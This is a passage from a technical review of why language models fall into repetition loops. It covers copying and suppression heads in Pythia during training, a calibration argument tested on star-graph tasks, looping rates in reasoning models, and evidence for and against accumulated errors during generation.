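Pythia 160M's accuracy starts near 0.5, falls to 0.317 at step 2,000, then recovers and ends close to 1. At the low point, the model gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the correct name 1.2 per cent. Its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text keeps falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000, so it is still getting better at predicting text in general while its accuracy on this task drops.

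To separate copying from frequency, Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the second "John" with a third name at step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 0.309 to 0.504 on the prompts in this test, mainly because the logit of "John" fell. Changing a nearby filler word had a much smaller effect. The early preference for the repeated name therefore depends on the context and not just on how common the name is.

#### The heads that copy

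To find the cause, they selected 21 of the model's 144 attention heads that seemed to make the answer worse. On new prompts, they replaced these heads' contribution to the final prediction with the heads' average output on prompts without a repeated name. This raised the logit of the correct name relative to the repeated one by 0.80, about as much as the average preference for the wrong name. In the two larger models, the increases were 0.29 and 0.38.

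Dahiya and Blondin tested whether these heads raise the repeated name by copying it. They left the prompt unchanged but replaced the information that the heads read at the first "John" with information from a prompt that had the other name there. The logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the other name rose by 2.3, which shows that the heads carry the identity of the name they read.

Two mentions raised a name's logit by less than the sum of the effects of each mention alone, so the model doesn't appear to give a name an extra boost for being repeated. A simpler explanation is that the early model copies names from the context with little regard to their role, and "John" gets more support because it is mentioned twice.

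As a further check, they compared the selected heads with 200 other sets of heads that had similar attention patterns and output strength. Replacing the selected heads improved the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing any of the other sets improved it by at most 0.06. The result was much less clear in a second 160-million-parameter model that they trained themselves, where the selected heads improved the difference by 0.319 and the best of the other sets improved it by 0.316.

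#### The head that suppresses

In the finished 160-million-parameter model, the head that most favours the correct name directs 0.934 of its attention from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. At step 2,000, when the model performs worst, the same head directs less than 0.01 of its attention there and has almost no effect on the logit. By step 3,000, this attention has risen to 0.849 and the model has begun to recover.

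Multiplying the head's output by 16 at step 2,000 raised the accuracy only from 0.317 to 0.363, so the head isn't simply too weak at that point. Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged, which raised accuracy to well above 0.5 in all three models.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy with the final suppressing head | Share of the total improvement recovered | Share recovered with eight random heads |
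|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.317 (step 2,000) | 0.687 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.293 (step 2,000) | 0.893 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.363 (step 1,000) | 0.810 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The total improvement is the change in the average logit difference between the low point and the end of training. Adding the weights of eight random heads from the finished model recovered little of it, so later weights aren't enough by themselves. The suppressing head is only part of the explanation, since the finished 160-million-parameter model still had an accuracy of 0.78 with that head's contribution removed. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding the final weights of eight heads that raise the correct name increased the share of the improvement recovered from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent.

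These interventions are much stronger evidence about the order of learning than curves of repetitive output. They show that copying already harms the answer while suppression is almost absent, and that adding the suppression learned later corrects much of the error. McDougall and colleagues had suggested checking whether copying and suppression heads form together, and in this task suppression clearly comes later.

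### Does the order hold in other models?

The early preference for the repeated name also appeared in all nine further versions of Pythia 160M, which had different random seeds, orders of the training data or starting weights. Their lowest accuracies ranged from 0.147 to 0.363. Much larger models showed the preference too, with accuracies of 0.323 for Pythia 6.9B and 0.420 for Pythia 12B at step 2,000, although Dahiya and Blondin didn't trace individual heads in these models.

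In two independently trained GPT-2 models, replacing the output of the head that later became the main suppressor changed almost nothing at step 1,500, although both models preferred the wrong name. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other. The main suppressor was a different head in each model, so the order of learning seems more consistent than the particular heads involved.

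The evidence from OLMo-1B is weaker. At step 1,000, its accuracy was 0.437, only slightly below chance, and replacing its internal state at the second mention of the repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.04. At the end of training, the same replacement reduced the logit difference by 5.1. The model had evidently learned to use information about the second mention that was slightly harmful at first, but this doesn't show that copying and suppressing heads caused the change.

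A similar pattern appears in a task about facts. The prompt states the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first one again, so the second capital competes with the correct answer. Accuracy fell to 0.083 at step 3,000 and recovered to 0.917 by the end. A head that later suppresses the competing answer had little effect during the dip. This reversal did not occur when the model had to choose a verb form that agreed with the subject rather than with a nearer noun.

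### Copying the wrong word is not the same as repeating too much

The two-name task shows that an early model copies the wrong word. The learning-bias account also has to explain why a model repeats a word where people would introduce a new one. The task does not test this, because "Mary" and "John" have both already occurred, so both are repetitive tokens, and even the finished model solves the task by copying. Copy suppression in "All's fair in love and war" is closer to this problem, but McDougall and colleagues studied it only in finished models.

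The early preference also has little effect on generated text. At the low point of Pythia 160M, greedy decoding produced neither name on 98.67 per cent of the prompts. The model gave the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one, but it usually gave some other token a higher probability than either.

More importantly, Pythia's accuracy reaches its lowest point within the first 3,000 of 143,000 steps and recovers soon afterwards. The error, like the initial collapse of the hidden states, is therefore gone long before training would normally stop.

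Neither of the two small models that Dahiya and Blondin trained on ordinary web text developed the strong correction seen in Pythia. One ended with a slight preference for the correct name after 200,000 steps, while the other still preferred the repeated name after 105,000. Weakening the information about the repetition improved the answer at almost every checkpoint of both models.

### Why suppression might come later

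Dahiya and Blondin don't explain why Pythia learns copying first. Perhaps suppression has nothing to correct until copying exists. The head in GPT-2 Small, for example, attends to a word because earlier layers already predict it. The model would then learn suppression second even if it were as simple as copying, so the order alone would not be evidence of a simplicity bias. But this would not explain how long the delay lasts.

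The delay may depend on how rare the exceptions are. Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98 per cent of the examples, the correct answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol matched the first, and the correct answer was the middle one. In all ten training runs, accuracy on these rare examples first fell below chance, because the models followed the common rule where it didn't apply. This is the same imbalance as in the two-weight example, where the model learns a general bonus for repetition before it learns a correction that few examples require.

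They also trained larger models from scratch on Wikipedia text mixed with two-name sentences. When these sentences replaced 5 or 15 per cent of the training sequences, accuracy on unfamiliar names fell below 0.5 and then recovered to about 0.9. At 30 per cent, accuracy did not dip, but it ended at only 0.757. Without any added sentences, the model never learned the exception. It still preferred the repeated name after 40,000 steps, and its final accuracy was 0.283.

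## When the non-repetitive continuation is hard to learn

A model may never learn some of the exceptions, however long it trains. Pipis and colleagues show that such a model can loop under greedy decoding even if it gives repetition exactly the right probability. The repeat is easy to predict, but the model must split the remaining probability among continuations it cannot tell apart, so the repeat can still be the most likely single choice.

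### One easy repeat against several hard alternatives

Suppose a model is writing a proof and can either restate a known fact or take the next step. It can restate a fact by copying, but the right next step depends on the problem. Pipis and colleagues call these options actions and imagine $n$ equally common kinds of context. In contexts of kind $i$, the next action in the training text is a hard action $a_i$ with probability $1-p$, or an easy action $a_0$, shared by all kinds, with probability $p$. The model can't distinguish the kinds of context, so it must give the actions the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them.

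Their Proposition 3.1 states that maximum-likelihood training then leads to

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

The proof starts from the average loss over all contexts:

$$L = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so the model can raise one only by lowering another. At the minimum, a small increase in any of them must reduce the loss at the same rate, because otherwise moving probability from one action to another would reduce it further. If $\mu$ is this common rate, then

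$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \mu, \qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu$$

So $q_0 = p/\mu$ and each $q_i = (1-p)/(n\mu)$. These add up to $1/\mu$, which means $\mu = 1$. The loss is convex, so there is no other minimum.

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the model gives the easy action probability 0.3 and each hard action 0.14, so greedy decoding always repeats. A model that could distinguish the contexts would give the correct hard action 0.7, and greedy decoding would never repeat. The easy action is the most probable whenever $n$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$. For $p = 0.3$ this threshold is 2.33, so three indistinguishable alternatives are enough. If people repeated only 5 per cent of the time, it would take 20.

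As in the earlier example with 35 contexts, the model does not overestimate repetition, and only the rank of the repeat has changed, from second to first. More training wouldn't help, because the model's loss at these positions, 1.74, is already the lowest it can reach. A model that could distinguish the contexts would have a loss of 0.61. Unlike Guan and Huang's account, this explanation doesn't depend on training stopping too early.

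In a language model, an action, such as writing a sentence of a proof, usually takes several tokens. Pipis and colleagues apply the proposition to these multi-token chunks, because the cross-entropy loss of a chunk is the sum of the losses of its tokens. This works for the probabilities of whole chunks, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If three of the five possible next steps begin with "Suppose", that word has a probability of 0.42, and greedy decoding chooses it over a repeat that begins with another word. The model then starts a new step, though it may not be the right one. The mechanism is therefore strongest when the possible next steps begin with different words.

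### A step that transformers fail to learn

To produce this kind of confusion in a real transformer, Pipis and colleagues adapted a task from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. The task uses a star graph, in which several branches lead from a central root node. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's edges and a goal node at the end of one branch, then has to write the path from the root to the goal. The nodes get new random labels in each example, so the model can't memorise the answers.

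Every step except the first is easy. Inside a branch, each node has only one outgoing edge, so the model can look up the current node in the edge list and copy the node that follows it, much as an induction head does. At the root, the model has to work out which branch ends at the goal.

During training, the model always sees the correct path up to the current node, so it quickly learns the lookup rule. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Once the rule predicts all the later nodes, only the first step still trains the model to plan ahead, and that isn't enough for it to learn how. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models without showing them the correct earlier nodes, which makes the cheat impossible, the models could learn the task.

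*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) shows why the first step is hard to learn on its own. Once the model has learned the shortcut, finding the right branch is at least as hard as learning a parity function, which computes whether a list of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Changing any one bit reverses the answer, so a rule that uses only some of the bits is no better than guessing, and gradient descent has no partial solution to improve on.

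*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports the order in which the model learns the task. The model first learns to write the given start node, then the given target, which always comes at the same position, and then the nodes along the branch. On the first step after the start, overfitting raises accuracy on the training graphs, but accuracy on new graphs stays at chance. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level performance across graphs of several sizes.

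In this task, learning the simple rule first delays the harder rule and also removes most of the training signal needed to learn it. This effect is stronger than the learning-bias account requires, but it is not in itself a bias towards repetition, because a model that fails the original task picks an arbitrary branch and follows it to the wrong end without looping.

### Adding an easy way back

Pipis and colleagues replaced the direct path with a random walk that sometimes starts over, as a reasoning model does when it abandons an attempt. They also added a start node with a single edge to the root. At every node, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start, which they call a reset, with probability 0.3. Repetition in this task means returning to a node that the walk has already visited. Under the usual definition, every next token would be repetitive, because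 all the node labels already occur in the edge list.

They trained a 12-layer transformer with 85 million weights on 2 million walks for 100,000 steps. The harder version of the task has five branches of four steps each. If the model can't tell the branches apart, the proposition predicts a probability of 0.3 for a reset at the root and 0.14 for each branch. Greedy decoding would then alternate between the start and the root.

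The trained model looped at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.2, it went from the root back to the start an average of 6.16 times per walk and reached the goal in 19.83 per cent of walks, about the same as guessing among five branches. With greedy decoding, it did worse than chance.

The proposition gives a rough idea of how many loops to expect. A temperature of 0.2 raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, so a reset probability of 0.3 becomes 0.90 when the alternatives are five branches at 0.14 each. A model that ignored the earlier part of the walk would then reset about nine times before choosing a branch. A model that gave the correct branch a probability of 0.7 would reset on only about one visit in 70. The transformer falls between these two cases, but much closer to the first. It has access to the whole walk, and its reset probability generally drifted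 down over repeated visits.

When the branches were only two steps long, the same network learned to choose the correct branch. It solved almost every graph at all temperatures and looped much less.

In another version of the harder task, the training walks sometimes take wrong branches. At the root, a walk takes the correct branch with probability 0.5 and each of the four wrong ones with probability 0.05, and it still resets with probability 0.3. At the end of a wrong branch, it always returns to the start. Models trained on these walks rarely reached the goal under greedy decoding but improved as the temperature rose, because they tried more branches. Their walks were still much longer than a perfect learner's.

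Text can be too repetitive even when the learner's reset probability is right. After entering the correct branch, the walk needs three more forward steps in a row, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343. A perfect learner reaches the goal on 17 per cent of its visits to the root and needs about six visits on average. A learner that gives every branch 0.14 succeeds on only 4.8 per cent of its visits and needs about 21. Both reset with probability 0.3 at the root and sample at temperature 1, but the second learner's text is more repetitive because it fails and restarts more often. Excess repetition under pure sampling therefore does not prove that a model overestimates repetition at any single position.

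### When the reset probability itself is too high

The proposition describes the end of training. Pipis and colleagues found that earlier in training, the model does give the reset too much probability. In two of their experiments, the reset probability at the root averaged 0.372 and 0.430 after 1,000 of 100,000 steps, instead of 0.3. By the end of training on the harder graph, it was close to 0.3. This pattern fits both the learning-bias account and the calibration argument. The model first gives the easy repeat too much probability, then further training removes most of the excess, while the repeat remains the top prediction.

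Small models still overestimate repetition by a large amount. Pipis and colleagues trained networks of three sizes on the graph with two-step branches, using 50 possible node labels instead of 30 to make the task harder for the small ones.

| Layers | Weights | Average reset probability at the root | Success in reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 million | 0.745 | Below chance |
| 2 | 14.2 million | 0.472 | About chance at best |
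| 12 | 85 million | 0.286 | Nearly perfect |

The one-layer model often wrote edges that don't exist in the graph, which explains why it did worse than guessing. Since the 12-layer model solves this version, the smaller models must struggle because of their limited capacity. Even the large network fails on the harder graph, although it has enough capacity to represent the solution, and both kinds of difficulty lead to loops.

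However, Pipis and colleagues calculated these averages from the models' own walks, which can inflate the figures. If the average covers every visit to the root, walks that return there more often count more. Suppose a model gives the reset a probability of 0.1 on half of all graphs, where it visits the root once, and 0.5 on the other half, where it visits the root ten times. Its average over graphs is 0.3, but its average over visits is 0.46.

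Long loops are also rare in the training data. The probability that a training walk resets at ten successive visits to the root is about 6 in a million, so a model that has already looped ten times is continuing a prefix unlike almost anything in its training data. An average of 0.745 may partly reflect the model's behaviour on such prefixes. Measuring all models on the same fixed prefixes would avoid both problems, but Pipis and colleagues plot curves for fixed contexts without giving the values. The published averages are therefore good evidence of an excess on generated prefixes but weaker evidence of one on golden prefixes.

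### Choosing the same wrong branch again

Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walk chooses each of the five branches with probability 0.2 and returns to the start whenever it reaches the wrong end. A model only has to learn that the branches are equally likely.

The trained model came very close. In its greedy walks, the branch it visited most had a probability of about 0.21. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, even if it is ahead by only one percentage point. If the same branch is still ahead on the next visit, the model takes it again, although it has already reached the wrong end that way.

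Pipis and colleagues compared the model's rankings of the branches on consecutive visits to the root. The top-ranked branch was the same in 80.46 per cent of cases and the second-ranked branch in 60.29 per cent. These figures were corrected in October 2026 from 96.7 and 76.7 per cent. Unrelated rankings would agree on the top branch 20 per cent of the time. If only the top-ranked branch tended to persist and the others were reshuffled at each visit, the second-ranked branch would stay the same about 24 per cent of the time. The observed 60.29 per cent is much higher, which suggests that the model keeps most of its ranking from one visit to the next.

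Pipis and colleagues call this an inductive bias of transformers towards temporally correlated errors. The behaviour may be less strange than the term suggests. Each step of the training walk is chosen without regard to where the walk has been, so a model that learned to ignore the earlier part of the walk would rank the branches the same way on every visit. To escape a loop under greedy decoding, a model would need either errors that vary from visit to visit or a learned tendency to avoid branches it has tried. When Pipis and colleagues made the training walk slightly less likely to choose a branch it had already visited, the models looped less.

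A further experiment combines a hard choice with persistent errors. The graph has ten branches, and the training walk takes the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. A model that can't distinguish the branches starts by giving each a probability of 0.1. Once the walk has visited a wrong branch and come back, that branch is recognisable, and the training walk returns to it with probability 0.125. The other nine branches share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the model's most probable choice is the wrong branch that the walk has already visited.

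The trained model behaved much like this. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 15.0 per cent of walks and visited its most frequent branch 16.89 times on average, while a perfect learner would go straight to the goal. At a temperature of 1, the trained model reached the goal in 79.8 per cent of walks.

### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues developed their account to explain why reasoning models loop. They gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and collected 20 responses per problem. OpenThinker3 was trained by distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from text generated by a larger teacher model, here QwQ-32B.

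| Model | Responses with a loop under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the gap between 30 and 4 per cent must come from errors in what the student learned. The gap doesn't show what kind of errors they are. The student is also much smaller than the teacher, so this comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size.

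The rates depend on the threshold, which counts a response as looping only if the same 30 tokens occur at least 20 times. If ten occurrences of a ten-token sequence were enough, 84 per cent of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses and 49 per cent of QwQ-32B's would count as looping. But when Pipis and colleagues read the additional cases, nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula used repeatedly in a solution. The smaller models in both families loop more under either definition.

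Looping is also more common on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues selected 20 easy and 20 hard problems for each model, based on its accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 per cent of its responses to the hard problems and 13 per cent of those to the easy ones. Length could explain part of the difference, because a longer response has more chances to loop. But if every token carried the same risk, the responses to hard problems would have to be about five times as long to explain the whole gap.

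Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models are an exception because they looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, then kept repeating that they were about to present it in plain text. Trouble solving the problem can't explain those loops, though the models may have had trouble learning how to finish.

Some responses resemble the walks on star graphs. Given a problem in which twelve letters form six two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings. It then repeatedly wrote that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order, at a point where its teacher was much more likely to find a useful next step. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the student reached a contradiction, then started again and made the same mistake several more times, reaching the same contradiction each time. These examples make the two mechanisms plausible, but nobody can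 list all the possible next steps in a real proof and measure the probability of each, as Pipis and colleagues could on the graphs.

The account also requires the easy repeat to be reasonably common in the training data. Reasoning traces contain many restatements, checks and fresh starts, which may explain why the reasoning models in the Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4 families looped while the instruction-tuned versions rarely did. Newer models also loop. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on Arabic-centric models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, attributes repetition loops to supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to imitate examples that included many reasoning traces. After that stage, the models looped in 13.8 per cent of cases on average, until a short corrective stage reduced the rate to 1.2 per cent.

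### A disagreement about model size

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) by contrast attribute looping to the way models generate text rather than to limited capacity. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes, and found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation.

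They counted two types of loop, and their own results look different when the two are separated. In a statement loop, the model repeats sentences, as in the examples from Pipis and colleagues. In a numerical loop, it repeats a cycle of digits.

| Model | Statement loops | Numerical loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 44.86% | 17.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 37.14% | 19.14% |
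| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 36.00% | 14.00% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 10.43% | 18.86% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 5.43% | 21.99% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 4.29% | 26.43% |

Statement loops become less common as models get larger in both families. Numerical loops become more common in Qwen3 and show no clear trend in the distilled models. When the two types are added together, the decline in statement loops is no longer visible in Qwen3, where the combined rate stays between 27 and 31 per cent. It is still visible in the distilled models, where the combined rate falls from 62 to 50 per cent. The effect of size is also hard to see when comparing across families, because the smallest Qwen3 model has far fewer statement loops than the largest distilled one. Size therefore seems to matter for the kind of loop that Pipis and colleagues describe, but how a model was trained matters more.

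The evidence against distillation as a cause is somewhat better. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15.43 per cent of the problems, while the standard reasoning version looped on 29.29 per cent. So learning from a teacher's text can't be harmful in general. But this doesn't contradict Pipis and colleagues' argument, which is about how a student compares with its own teacher.

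Duan and colleagues agree that difficulty starts many loops. Statement loops usually began when the model could not find a solution but kept trying. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before the loop. The model is typically uncertain how to continue at these points. The sentences also began to repeat the same meaning before they repeated word for word.

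Liquid AI gives a similar explanation. When a model is uncertain, it falls back on tokens that are probable in many contexts, and these can restart the same line of reasoning. In about 20,000 loops from an early checkpoint of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model, the repetition began most often with "the" (11.4 per cent), followed by "So" (4.5 per cent), "Alternatively" (3.2 per cent) and "Wait" (2.6 per cent). The figure for "the" is weak evidence by itself because the word is so common in English. "Alternatively" and "Wait" are better evidence, but reasoning traces often use them even when they don't loop. To show that these words are fallbacks, Liquid AI would have to compare how often they start a loop with how often they appear at equally uncertain points that don't lead to one.

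## Error accumulation during generation

A model that falls back on a familiar phrase then has to continue from that phrase. The error-accumulation account traces repetition to this use of the model's own output. It has four premises:

1. Maximum-likelihood training uses only golden prefixes.
2. During generation, the prefix comes to differ from the training text because it contains the model's own mistakes.
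3. The model predicts less accurately on such prefixes, so mistakes lead to more mistakes.
4. These mistakes take the form of repetition.

The first premise describes the training procedure, and the mismatch in the second is called exposure bias. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, point out that maximum-likelihood training moves the model's distribution over whole texts towards the human one. If the two matched perfectly, prefixes sampled from the model would follow the same distribution as prefixes from human text. Exposure bias therefore has to start from some error in learning, which a learning bias could cause.

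### Mistakes can lead to incoherence instead

Even if mistakes do multiply, they need not be repetitive. An unfamiliar prefix could just as well make a model ramble.

The theory doesn't settle the direction. Entropy, in this context, is the average of −log probability over a model's own samples, so it measures how unpredictable the model's text is. Ideally, it would equal the model's loss on human text. If the model's average excess loss is $\epsilon$ per token, the two can differ at step $t$ by as much as

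$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\epsilon t}$$

under the worst-case bound by Braverman and colleagues. With an excess loss of 0.01, the gap at step 400 could be as large as 2.01, a factor of about 7 in perplexity. But the bound limits only the size of the gap. Entropy that is too high makes text incoherent, and entropy that is too low makes it repetitive.

Pure sampling drifts towards incoherence. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested four families of models of up to about 70 billion parameters, mostly before instruction tuning. Each model read 128 tokens of human text and continued it by sampling. The entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

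Cao and colleagues explain the rise by rare tokens. In their simplified model, generation goes off course whenever the model writes a token that it saw only once in training. The probability of doing so shrinks with the number of training tokens $m$ as

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly token frequencies fall from the most common token to the rarest. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33. The exponents that they measured for model size were similar, at around −0.05 for text and −0.3 for code. At these rates, a model a hundred times larger would have about 21 per cent less of this error on text and 75 per cent less on code.

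Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so an accumulation of improbable tokens can't explain why it loops more than any other common decoding method. If accumulated mistakes cause greedy loops, those mistakes must be choices that are too predictable.

### Measuring accumulated error

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct attempt to connect error accumulation with repetition. It treats text generation as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. For example, a car might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings never show how to return from the edge of the road, so a small steering error can take the car somewhere it has no example to follow. Training on golden prefixes has the same weakness, because human-written text doesn't show how to recover from a model's mistakes.

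Arora and colleagues compare the model's probabilities $p$ with those of an ideal writer, the oracle $o$. The error at one position is the average of

$$\log \frac{o(w)}{p(w)}$$

over next words $w$ drawn from the oracle. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error on golden prefixes and $R(l)$ the total error over the first $l$ positions of generated text. Without accumulation, $R(l)$ would be $l\epsilon$. In the worst case, where early mistakes spoil everything that follows, it could reach $l^2\epsilon$. The excess accumulated error is the percentage by which the total exceeds the no-accumulation value:

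$$100 \times \frac{R(l) - l\epsilon}{l\epsilon}$$

For example, if the error averages 0.1 per token on golden prefixes, the total error over 100 tokens would be 10 without accumulation. If the measured total on generated prefixes is 16, the excess is 60 per cent. In the worst case, the total would be 1,000, an excess of 9,900 per cent.

Arora and colleagues applied this measure to the smallest GPT-2 model, using 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikitext-103 and texts of up to 512 tokens. Since no true oracle exists, they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikitext-103 instead. The total error grew faster than text length, and they describe the growth as nearly quadratic. It was still far below the worst case, which is an excess of 49,900 per cent for a text of 500 tokens.

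| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (5 continuations) | 69.7% | 80.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 61.0% | 89.9% |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.94) | 48.7% | 22.2% |
| Pure sampling | 39.4% | 18.8% |
| Top-k (k = 100) | 35.4% | 16.9% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| Written by people | – | 2.7% |

Among the four sampling methods, more excess error always goes with more repetition. But beam search has more excess error than greedy decoding and less repetition. The increases also differ in size. From nucleus sampling to greedy decoding, excess error rises by a quarter while repetition quadruples.

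Arora and colleagues argue that accumulation must be responsible because the decoding method doesn't change the model's error on golden prefixes. This doesn't follow, because the decoding method also determines how small differences in probability turn into choices, and greedy decoding can repeat a word every time even from a perfectly calibrated model. Repetition could also cause the excess error rather than result from it, since a loop is itself an unusual prefix, on which the model and the substitute oracle may well disagree.

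The substitute oracle is another problem because it also learned only from golden prefixes. On strange text, the measure shows how far two related models disagree, and neither reliably predicts what a person would write next.

The figure for pure sampling is in some ways better evidence, because this method uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Text sampled this way repeated four-token sequences about seven times as often as human text did. That supports the fourth premise more than Holtzman and colleagues' low loop rate for GPT-2 Large does, although a text can reuse phrases without looping. But the model was trained on general web pages, and Arora and colleagues compared its output with Wikipedia articles, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of text.

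In their results, validation loss correlated almost perfectly across text lengths with the error on golden prefixes (0.9997), but only weakly with the error per token during generation (0.40). Early stopping at the lowest validation loss therefore does not select for a model with low error during generation.

### Recovery from a bad prefix

Tianxing He and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by varying the text a model had to continue. They gave a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikitext-103 the opening of an article, followed either by more of the real article or by the model's own continuation. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. If mistakes accumulate, these tokens should be worse after the model's own continuation than after the real text, and the gap should widen as the continuation gets longer.

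Generated text was hardly worse after generated prefixes than after real ones. Scores for quality and diversity were at most about 1 per cent better after real prefixes. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the final version of the paper, reports that this still held for prefixes of 100 tokens. People who rated the new text from 0 to 5 gave it 3.61 after 60 tokens of a real article and 3.59 after 60 generated tokens. Their ratings of how well it fitted the context differed slightly more, at 3.93 and 3.80, but that comparison is unfair to generated prefixes, whose lower quality makes them harder to fit.

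He and colleagues also compared probabilities directly. So that they would know the true probabilities, they used one trained transformer as the source of text and trained a smaller one on its samples. The smaller model was a poor copy, with a perplexity of 84 on real articles against the source's 24, which left plenty of room for mistakes to accumulate. Yet its predictions were only 1 to 3 per cent further from the true ones on its own prefixes than on the source's, and the gap did not grow with length.

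The test can detect a damaged prefix. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the prefix, the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones rose by almost 90 per cent. But the longer the model wrote after a shuffled prefix, the closer the quality of its text came to normal. He and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

Some of the disagreement with Arora and colleagues comes from text length. If the 39.4 per cent excess for pure sampling grew in proportion to length over 512 tokens, it would be about 8 per cent over the first 100. That is still more than He and colleagues found, perhaps because the two groups measure error differently. Arora and colleagues use a log ratio, which can become very large when the model gives almost no probability to a word that is likely under the oracle, whereas the distances He and colleagues use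 have an upper limit.

Other evidence supports error accumulation. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), people rated the long outputs of a model trained by maximum likelihood much lower than its short ones. When the model predicted each word from the preceding reference text, its accuracy hardly changed with length, so later words were not simply harder to predict. However, the ratings measured overall quality and don't show that the longer outputs were more repetitive.

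Self-recovery is also limited evidence about loops, because He et al. used pure sampling, with top-k sampling as a check. Both methods can leave a repeated phrase by chance, and neither loops often. The results make it unlikely that ordinary mistakes accumulate in sampled text of about 100 tokens, but a model that recovers from shuffled words under sampling might still be unable to leave a loop under greedy decoding.

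### The text just before a loop

If accumulated mistakes cause loops, the text should deteriorate before the repetition begins. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) looked for this deterioration in GPT-2. The model looped in 93 per cent of its greedy outputs and less than 1 per cent of its sampled ones.

In paired comparisons, the text before a loop was recognisable as machine-generated 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another language model, RoBERTa, also gave this text a lower likelihood. GPT-2's hidden states began to drift about ten tokens before the repetition.

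This order of events fits the account, but it doesn't show that the odd text caused the loop. Since 93 per cent of greedy outputs loop, almost any greedy text precedes a loop, so the signs might be typical of greedy text. Uncertainty about how to continue might also cause both the odd text and the repetition that follows. Researchers could separate these possibilities by repairing the odd passage by hand and checking whether the loop still follows.

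The contrast between decoding methods is a problem for the simplest version of the error-accumulation account. Pure sampling regularly draws improbable words, so its prefixes contain many mistakes, but it almost never loops. Mistakes in the prefix could therefore cause loops only in combination with a decoding method that keeps choosing the most probable word.

### Self-conditioning in newer models

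The third premise has much stronger support from recent work on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Without written reasoning, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

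The share of correct turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline isn't just one wrong total carried forward. To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

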